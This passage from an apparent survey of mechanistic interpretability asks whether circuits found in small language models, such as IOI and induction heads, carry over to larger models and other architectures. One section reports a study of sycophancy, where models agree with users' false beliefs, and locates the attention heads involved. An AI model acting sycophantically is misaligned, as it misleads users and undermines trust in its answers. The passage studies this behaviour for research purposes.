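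Lieberum and colleagues therefore carried over a set of techniques from research on small models, including activation patching. With these, they found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from a run with a different right answer was enough to produce most of the model's normal performance on that answer. Among the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right label and copy it. Other heads, called content gatherers, collect information from the text of the right answer and write it into the correct letter heads' queries. Content gatherers act on correct letter heads much as S-inhibition heads act on name movers in IOI, except that S-inhibition heads direct attention away from something rather than towards it.

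The heads attended to the labels themselves. An analogy with induction heads would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model copies each label onto the answer text that follows it, then attends to the right text to retrieve the label.

Lieberum and colleagues had less success in explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that these dimensions encode a label's place in a list, such as "second item". This was at best part of the explanation, because if it were all of it, the compressed heads should have worked equally well with other labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

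Researchers can also apply findings from large models to small ones. Merullo and colleagues used this study's idea of content gatherers to describe heads in GPT-2 medium, which is about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla.

More recent research has also started with large models. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Meta's Llama-3-70B keeps track of what characters in a story believe, and also analysed a version with 405 billion parameters. In one experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model, they copied the model's internal state at the last token from one story into another. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed which of the story's two drinks the model looked up. Copying it after layer 56 replaced the answer with the drink from the other story, which suggests the model had finished looking it up by then.

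### A test with up to 72 billion parameters

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the widest comparison across model sizes. It studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each of 12 models twice, first by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and then by how much it differed between users with correct and incorrect opinions. For a model with *N* heads, Pandey compared the top √*N* from each ranking, which would have about one head in common by chance.

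| Family | Model size (parameters) | Top heads in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 87%, 62%, 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 32B, 72B | 58%, 59%, 67% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B, 70B | 66%, 79% |

The overlap doesn't shrink consistently with size, unlike the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks and different measures of importance. Like Merullo's 78%, these figures compare two tasks within each model. Only the relation between the tasks recurs, since individual heads have no fixed counterparts in models of other sizes.

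Ablation results were less consistent. When Pandey removed the shared heads from Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed. In models with 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads did not have the expected effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, like that of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Patching supports this explanation, because restoring the shared heads' activity restored the behaviour and restoring random heads did not. Even so, anyone who predicted from Gemma-2-2B that removing these heads would make a much larger model sycophantic would have been wrong.

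### Which claims survive growth in size?

Of the four claims distinguished earlier, the best supported is that a larger model has the same types of component, with exceptions such as the negative mover. The tests also support the claim that it follows the same algorithm, but mainly for IOI and only at the level of the three main steps. The direct evidence for both claims comes from GPT-2 and from Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia 2.8B is about 18 times the size of Pythia 160M, while Mistral's Large 4 is more than 350 times the size of Pythia 2.8B. An argument from Pythia to Large 4 therefore extends over a much larger difference in size than the tests did, and also over a change of family.

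Claims about where a component sits in the network are unreliable even between models of similar size in the same family. Claims that a component explains a broader ability have been tested most widely, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but the results are mixed. Several models each use the same attention heads for related tasks, but how much the behaviour depends on those heads can change with model size.

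### Predicting a larger model's circuit

All these studies analysed the larger model directly. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict its circuit from the smaller model's instead. They first give every head and MLP block in the source model a score for its importance to a task. A matrix *W* then converts this list of scores, *s*, into scores for the target's components:

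*ŝ* = *sW*.

For Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters, *W* has 528 rows, one for each component of the source, and 700 columns, one for each component of the target.

The method, called DFA, learns *W* by testing its predictions on the target. It turns each predicted score into a number *m* between 0 and 1, using the sigmoid function, so that a score of 2 becomes 0.88. It then runs the target on a corrupted prompt and gives each component the activation

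*m* × clean + (1 − *m*) × corrupted,

where "clean" is the component's activation on the original prompt. A component with *m* = 0.88 thus gets most of its normal activation back. Training adjusts *W* to minimise

KL(*P*, *P*′) + *λ* × (average *m*).

The first term measures how far the output probabilities *P*′ of the altered run are from the model's normal ones, *P*. The second term discourages the trivial solution of restoring everything, and *λ* sets its weight.

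To evaluate a prediction, Shao and colleagues kept different proportions of the highest-scoring components and measured faithfulness each time. The final score is the area under the resulting curve. They compared the predictions with direct attribution, which estimates each component's importance from gradients in the target itself. In the hardest setting, they trained *W* on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. The results for Llama-3 1B to 3B were:

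| | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random *W* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Direct attribution | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| DFA, unseen task | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DFA, scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

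DFA beat direct attribution on average, but this doesn't mean it found something better than the true circuit, because direct attribution is also only an estimate. Shao and colleagues label it "gold", but on arithmetic it did no better than a random matrix. Without the two arithmetic tasks, direct attribution scores higher, at 0.44 to DFA's 0.41. DFA also has an advantage because its training rewards restoring the target's output, which is close to what the final score measures. Even a faithful set of components may not be the one the model normally uses. *CircuitKIT* reports that one automated method found an IOI circuit that contained none of the known circuit's heads but was as faithful as the circuits found by other methods.

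The controls suggest that the source model contributes something. Scrambling its scores after training lowered the average to 0.30, and shuffling the columns of *W* lowered it to 0.27. Matching components by relative depth, without any training, did no better than chance. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, scrambling removed only about a third of the gain over chance, so much of that gain came from what *W* had learned about the target. A stricter control would be to learn a single mask for the target from the other five tasks, without source scores, and test it on the sixth.

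Results for other pairs of models were weaker relative to direct attribution:

| Source and target | DFA, unseen task (average) | Direct attribution (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows. In Llama-3, however, DFA scored slightly higher for the widest gap than for 1B to 3B. Transfer looked weaker by comparison because direct attribution worked much better on the 8B model. Transfer failed more clearly in Qwen2.5, where a random matrix also scored about 0.25.

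DFA also failed on IOI between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. It scored 0.25, the same as a random matrix, while direct attribution scored 1.42 (a circuit can score above 1 if it outperforms the full model). Training *W* on IOI itself didn't help. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found the same kinds of attention heads in both models, so a low DFA score is weak evidence that two mechanisms differ.

Learning *W* requires many runs of the target on clean and corrupted prompts, so DFA can't support an inference about a model that nobody has examined. It is useful once *W* has been learned, because a researcher can then predict the circuit for a further task without repeating the attribution on the target. The training tasks then provide other instances of the regularity on which the inference relies, which Russell asked for.

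## What happens when architecture or training data differ?

Models in one family differ mainly in size, but models from different families usually also differ in architecture, training text and tokenizer. A researcher who finds different mechanisms in two models from different families therefore can't immediately tell which difference was responsible. The researcher needs to know this to judge an argument from analogy, because on Bartha's account only a critical difference counts against the argument.

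### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Four were Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the others were Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All six answered at least 98% of 1,000 questions correctly. Bhardia and colleagues then swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and patched activations from one version into the other. An attention head scores 1 if patching it alone restores the whole difference between the two answers.

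In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. "Yes" and "no" prompts overlapped at the input to layer 24 but were clearly separated at the input to layer 25, which suggested that the two heads create the signal. The other Qwen models had one or two similar heads, all past the middle of the network. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts were already separated before the layer with the highest-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over more components.

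The scores support this conclusion for Gemma, whose top three heads scored 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07, but not for Llama, whose top two scored 0.23 and 0.09. Llama's best head stands out more than the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13. The circuits also vary among the Qwen models. The strongest connection between heads scored 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The plots can miss a signal that is small compared with other variation, so they are weak evidence about where the signal first appears.

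Size probably doesn't explain the contrast, since Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Llama-3-8B. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit number into fewer tokens, but that difference can't explain Gemma's result, because the numbers in Gemma's prompts start at the same positions as in Qwen2.5-7B's. Architecture and training text remain possible causes. Instruction training is another, because the Llama and Gemma models were versions further trained to follow instructions.

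### Four tasks in three models

Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, while the other two were trained on a web collection called DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 small MLP blocks instead of one large one, and only eight of them process each token, so the model uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters per token.

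All three models received the same prompts, made of words that are single tokens in every model's tokenizer. This precaution was useful because prompts alone can change the result. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits for different variants of a task within one model shared, on average, only 30% to 66% of their most important connections.

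Xu chose groups of heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and measured how often the right word was still the model's top prediction. The IOI results, as changes in percentage points, were:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
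| Heads that attend like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

On this measure each model depends most on a different type of head, but the measure exaggerates how much the models differ. All three nearly always rank the right name above the wrong one, and OLMoE's accuracy was low because some other word outranked both names on about 41% of prompts. Its 26-point gain must therefore come almost entirely from other words dropping below the right name, rather than from better choices between the two names.

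When Xu ablated Pythia 1B's apparent name movers, accuracy rose by 7 points. Ablating random heads from the same layers also raised accuracy, by 2.7 points on average with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point gain is weaker evidence against the name movers' role than it first seemed.

The logit difference between the two names avoids this problem. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly affected its top prediction but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to matter in all three models, as they do in GPT-2 small. The models differ most clearly in their previous-token heads, which only Pythia 1B needs for this task.

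The other three tasks were completing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The table gives the type of head with the largest harmful effect in each of the twelve cases.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | name mover, −18 |
| Later year | heads attending to the first year, −69 | heads attending to the first year, −1 (but a smaller logit difference) | previous-token, −6 |
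| Next in sequence | heads attending to the current item, −38 | heads attending to the current item, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| City lookup | heads attending to the right city, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

The Pythia figure for city lookup excludes heads that mainly attend to the first token of the prompt. With those heads included, ablation raised accuracy by 37 points.

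Xu emphasises that no two of the twelve cases share a main type of head at similar strength, though city lookup in OLMo and OLMoE is nearly a counterexample. Of the 66 possible pairs, 54 compare different tasks, and finding different heads for different tasks is not evidence against universality. The other 12 pairs compare two models on the same task. Three of these have the same main type of head, though in two of the three the effects differ greatly in size.

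OLMo and OLMoE were trained on the same collection of text and have similar attention layers, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of one difference, OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. Xu proposes that many abilities in mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads, which were the main type in three of OLMoE's four tasks. The evidence is thin, because on the year task ablating those heads lowered the score by 6 points and ablating the heads chosen for the task lowered it by 5, and OLMo also depends on previous-token heads for city lookup.

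Each of the three models also comes from a single training run, and chance alone can produce large differences between runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper, compares six copies of a 51-million-parameter transformer that differed only in their random seeds. All six learned to repeat a code word from earlier in a story. The heads identified for this task were in the first of eight layers in one copy and in the last three layers in the other five. Ablating the four heads identified in the first-layer copy cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating the heads in the positions that another copy used had no effect. The differences between OLMo and OLMoE may likewise reflect the seed rather than the experts, and finding out would require comparing several copies of each.

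### Does GPT-2 small fail at IOI?

Xu left GPT-2 small out of this comparison because its top prediction was the right name on only 13% of IOI prompts. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3%. Different sentence templates alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A likelier explanation is that these were two different networks. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained on FineWeb, a different web dataset, with the open-source program nanoGPT, so it is not the model OpenAI released. If Xu used the same network for IOI, which is very likely, the low score doesn't contradict the original result. This explanation doesn't account for the 79.7% accuracy that another paper reported for GPT-2 small.

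If this explanation is right, two networks with the same architecture but different training runs differed in whether they could do the task at all. Anyone arguing from GPT-2 small to another model with the same architecture would then need to check first whether that model can do the task, and consider how it was trained as well.

The FineWeb network also provided a direct test of changing the training data. After 17,600 steps, it continued training on a different web collection, OpenWebText, and the same five heads met the threshold for induction heads before and after the change. However, both collections are English web text, and the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens. A mechanism might survive this change and still depend on the data used early in training, or on whether the text includes code or other languages.

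### Grouped-query attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh proposes that circuits look different in Pythia and Qwen2.5 because of one architectural feature, grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values (a token's value is the information the head copies from it). While generating text, a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values, although each head keeps its own queries.

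Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. With *r* heads to a set, and heads and sets numbered from zero, head *i* computes

softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*ⱼᵀ / √*d*) *V*ⱼ,

where *j* is *i*/*r* rounded down and *d* is the length of each query.

Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals caused 80% damage.

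| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual questions were ones that all three models in a family could answer. This choice had a large effect, since four removals were enough when Pythia 6.9B was tested on every question it could answer. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the paper reports eight removals in its text but one in its table. Pythia 160M couldn't do the induction task, so its figure for that task means little.

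One removal also disables more heads in a Qwen model than in a Pythia model, because six or seven Qwen heads share each set of values and removing the set disables them all. The five highest-scoring IOI heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B, heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, all use the same set. Causing 80% damage on IOI therefore means disabling six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, so Qwen's circuit is no more concentrated than Pythia's. If the induction test worked the same way, six removals could disable up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 and 28 in the Pythia models of similar size. Only factual recall still looks clearly more concentrated in Qwen2.5.

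The IOI counts are also weak because the Pythia models only slightly preferred the right name before any removal, and a slight preference is easy to reduce by 80%. The models' average logit difference was 0.29 to 0.55, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B. A difference of 0.41, the figure for Pythia 1.4B, makes the right name about 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one.

Sharing keys and values can't explain the change within Qwen2.5 either, because the 0.5B and 1.5B models both have two sets of keys and values per layer. Between these two models, the most damaging removal moved from the last layer to the first for IOI, and from layer 4 to layer 0 for factual recall. Ablating the whole first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but three sizes are too few to tell an abrupt change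 from a gradual one. The two smaller models also differ in depth (24 layers against 28) and heads per layer (14 against 12), as well as size.

Other model families that use grouped-query attention, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3, don't consistently behave like Qwen2.5. Bhardia and colleagues found no dominant head in Gemma 2. Shao and colleagues could predict circuits in larger models from smaller ones much better in Llama 3 than in Qwen2.5.

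Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The prompts for factual recall differed too, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions.

### Does damage from the first layer reveal a circuit?

The first-layer damage in the two larger Qwen2.5 models looks like general disruption, since it affected factual recall as well as IOI, and all later layers depend on how the first layer processes the tokens.

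In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the removal made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.03. Confusion could still explain this, even though a confused model might be expected to have no preference. The wrong name occurs twice in an IOI prompt and the right name once, so a model that could no longer follow the sentence might favour the wrong name just because it is more frequent.

Xu used other heads from the same layer as a control, which is better than using middle-layer heads, as Venkatesh did. In OLMo, ablating five first-layer heads chosen for the sequence task lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average, so most of the damage was not specific to the chosen heads. Even in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP block was the only MLP block whose removal alone seriously harmed IOI.

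A first layer can still contain a task circuit. In the copy of the 51-million-parameter model that used first-layer heads, ablating the four task heads nearly destroyed the model's ability to recall the code word but raised the loss (prediction error) on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82. Ablating four other heads in that layer left recall intact, and ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss to 3.96. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* could thus separate the task heads from those the model needs for text in general.

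The same test would be easy to run on Qwen2.5. A researcher could remove a different set of keys and values from the first layer each time and measure the loss on ordinary text. Activation patching would also help, because it filters out processing that both prompts share. When Bhardia and colleagues patched heads at the last token of their number prompts, the highest-scoring head in Qwen2.5-7B was in layer 18. The task was different, but the result gives some reason to look beyond the first layer for the IOI circuit.

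### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba, a type of language model introduced in 2023, has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it with every token. Before the update, a short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. Only the state and the convolution move information between tokens.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, which removed two common confounds. To compare the two architectures, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

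These best correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a second copy of Pythia with a different random seed. A second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia scored 0.81, so even a perfect match between models would be unlikely to score higher. Of the 0.07 drop from 0.81 to 0.74, the change of seed accounts for 0.05 and the change of architecture for only another 0.02.

The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and so twice as many features to match. Most of the closest matches were simple features that any model of English text might need, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

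Wang, Ge and colleagues then traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, which transformers do with induction heads. Both kinds of model store a token together with the one before it and look up the pair later. In Mamba, the convolution combines the two tokens, and the information enters the state one token later than expected. The researchers judged the algorithm to be the same in both, but only qualitatively.

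Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found the same one-token shift in a model with 370 million parameters. They used IOI prompts with three names, two of which were repeated. Layer 39 of 48 was a bottleneck. Its convolution moved each name forward by one token, and they could make the model output a different name by editing the representations there.

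Ablation also suggested that layer 0 was important. To find out why, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked the movement of task information between tokens in every layer, then unblocked layers one by one until accuracy was about 90%. Layer 39 was always unblocked, but layer 0 stayed blocked in 82% of cases. Layer 0 was therefore mostly processing tokens in place, which is another reason to be cautious about the first-layer results in Qwen2.5.

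The IOI study is better evidence that the methods work on Mamba than that Mamba uses the same mechanism as GPT-2 small. It doesn't establish whether Mamba, like GPT-2 small, suppresses the repeated names before copying the remaining one.

The studies measured different things, so they don't establish whether data and tokenizer matter more than architecture. Features remained similar when attention was removed but the data and tokenizer stayed the same. However, two networks can have similar features and still use different heads to act on them, as the six copies with different seeds may well do. None of the studies compared Pythia's features with OLMo's or Qwen2.5's in the same way. If those features also matched well, the apparent contrast between the two sets of results would disappear.

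### Which differences matter?

| Difference | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Six copies of one model used different heads | Shown to matter for which heads do a task |
| Arrangement of heads | Adhikari's tiny networks learned different methods from the same sequences | Shown to matter in toy networks |
| Attention or Mamba | Similar features, but information stored one token later | Probably matters for details of the mechanism |
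| Grouped-query attention | Pythia compared with Qwen2.5 | Confounded with data, tokenizer and the unit of removal |
| Mixture of experts | OLMo compared with OLMoE | Confounded with random seed |
| Training text | Pythia compared with OLMo | Confounded with architecture and tokenizer |
| Instruction training | Qwen compared with Llama and Gemma | Confounded with model family |
| Tokenizer alone | None in these studies | Untested |
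| Handling of position alone | None in these studies | Untested |

There is now less reason to worry about the difference that seemed most likely to undermine the inference from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, which is how the models handle position. Tigges and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads also contribute to IOI in Pythia models, which rotate queries and keys to encode position, as Qwen2.5 does. The circuit's position signal therefore probably doesn't require the position vectors that GPT-2 small adds to its input. But Sun and Toneva measured low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia, so the position signal may work differently in the two families even if the types of head are the same.

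### A controlled experiment

To separate the confounded differences, researchers would have to train models themselves. They could combine two types of attention (ordinary and grouped-query), two collections of text and two tokenizers in all eight ways, and train five copies of each combination with different seeds. All 40 models would have the same number of layers and heads. Grouped-query attention uses fewer parameters, so the models with it would need slightly larger MLP blocks to match the others' parameter count. The two tokenizers would divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers would have to choose whether to give every model the same text or the same number of tokens. The same text seems better, because the question is what a model learns from the text.

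For each model, the researchers would measure the logit difference on IOI prompts whose names are single tokens in both tokenizers. They would ablate the outputs of individual heads, so that the ablations are comparable across both types of attention. They would also ablate random heads from the same layer as controls, and measure loss on ordinary text to check whether an ablation disrupts the model more generally.

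Suppose that the number of heads in the circuit varies between copies of the same model with standard deviation *s*. The difference between one ordinary model and one grouped-query model then has a standard error of √2 × *s*, or 1.4*s*, even if nothing else about them differs. With 20 models of each type, balanced across texts and tokenizers, the standard error of the difference in averages falls to

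*s* × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32*s*.

The researchers should also compare the two types of attention separately for each text and tokenizer. If sharing keys and values matters only with one tokenizer, the overall average would understate its effect there and suggest an effect where there is none.

A version that needs less compute would start with a trained Pythia model. Researchers could average the key and value weights within each group of heads, then train the altered model and the original on the same further text. Existing models were converted this way when grouped-query attention was introduced. But the altered model would inherit much of Pythia's circuit, so the experiment would test whether sharing keys and values changes an existing mechanism, not which mechanism would have formed if the heads had shared them from the start.

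## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

The best-known argument from small language models to large ones is that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning (using earlier text to improve later predictions) in models of any size. In-context learning is much broader than completing IOI sentences, since models use it on almost any text.

### How an induction head works

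*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains induction with the sequence A B C A B. Each letter stands for a token, and the repetition suggests that C comes next. To predict it, a model needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream. The vector at C now records that B came before it.
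2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any key recording a preceding B. Only C has such a key, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies C to the output, which raises C's logit.

One ordinary layer isn't enough, because without the first step the key at C would contain no information about B. The procedure depends only on the repetition, so it works for any tokens, even random ones.

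GPT-2 seems to have another method. An earlier head attends from the second B to the first and copies that token's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that the models it studies can't do this because they don't add positions to the residual stream.

Analysing the weights of large models was too complicated, so Olsson and colleagues counted any head as an induction head if, on repeated random text, it attended to the right token and raised that token's logit. A head in a large model can therefore qualify even if nobody knows how it works inside.

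### Two measures of in-context learning

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so lower is better. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how far the average loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

*L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀.

In most of the trained models, the loss is about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Since *e*^0.4 is about 1.5, these models typically give the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

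The other measure is few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", and the researcher checks whether the model continues with "Cairo". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't occur in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues discussed both measures and chose falling loss because it covers every way of using context and doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of tasks. They also thought it correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks.

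### Evidence from 34 models

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Models with more than one layer improved abruptly at in-context learning between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, their loss was typically less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models formed no induction heads and never learned much from context.

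Olsson and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation for the timing: a model may first learn to combine heads in different layers at that point, which would let induction heads and other mechanisms form together. The timing is also known less precisely for the large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

They therefore also changed the architecture. In the altered models, each token's key is a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

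*k*′ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1. The mixture does the previous-token head's job, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did improve abruptly, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual. This is evidence about what allows the mechanism to form, which ablating heads in a finished model can't provide.

Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence about what induction heads do came from ablation. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from these heads. They had no ablations for the large models. The compute needed to test every head grows roughly as *N*^1.33, where *N* is the number of parameters, so their 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10,000 times as much as a 13-million-parameter model.

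"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of heads from its largest model. When a sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends to the word that the model has to translate next. Another head handles lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head directs about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly. Both heads also qualify as induction heads when tested on random tokens. Induction heads can therefore do more than literal copying, but a few chosen examples are little evidence of how much of in-context learning they account for.

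Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence by type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

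### The argument from continuity

The last of Olsson and colleagues' six arguments extends their claim from small models to large ones. Models of all sizes above one layer go through the same abrupt change, improve by about the same amount and form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism changes, if it does, and why none of their measurements show it. They grade this argument "Analogy" and call its strength a matter of judgment.

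The continuity is weaker evidence than it looks, because this measure of in-context learning barely varies with size, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict text better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the measure starts at the 50th. So a new mechanism that helped mainly at the beginning of a text could go unnoticed.

The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that other mechanisms, which combine heads across layers, form during the same abrupt change as induction heads and together contribute more to in-context learning. Larger models have room for such mechanisms because they have more heads.

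### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested one such alternative, function-vector heads. These are attention heads that carry a function vector, which is a compact representation of a task. For example, if researchers extract a vector from prompts that contain pairs of opposites and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the model will give opposites.

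To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2% of heads by this score with the top 2% by induction score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads in one group usually scored higher on the other measure than about 90% of all heads. Ablating many induction heads therefore also removes heads that carry function vectors.

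Earlier ablations had seemed to support the view that induction heads explain in-context learning. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova ablated the highest-scoring induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that this significantly reduced performance on both language tasks and abstract patterns. Yin and Steinhardt also found that ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads.

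The result changed when the ablation spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two ablations had similar effects.

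The ranking reversed when in-context learning was measured by how much loss fell later in the context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀ more than ablating function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

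The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select these heads by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where they attend. This advantage remains even though Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks for scoring and 19 others for testing, so that no task counted twice. However, they used the same selection method at every model size, so the advantage doesn't readily explain why the gap grows with size.

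### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that large models also have more than one way to copy. They studied four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. For example, a model repeating a passage may have to copy "windowpane" next, which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Token-level induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept-level induction heads attend to "ane", the word's last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

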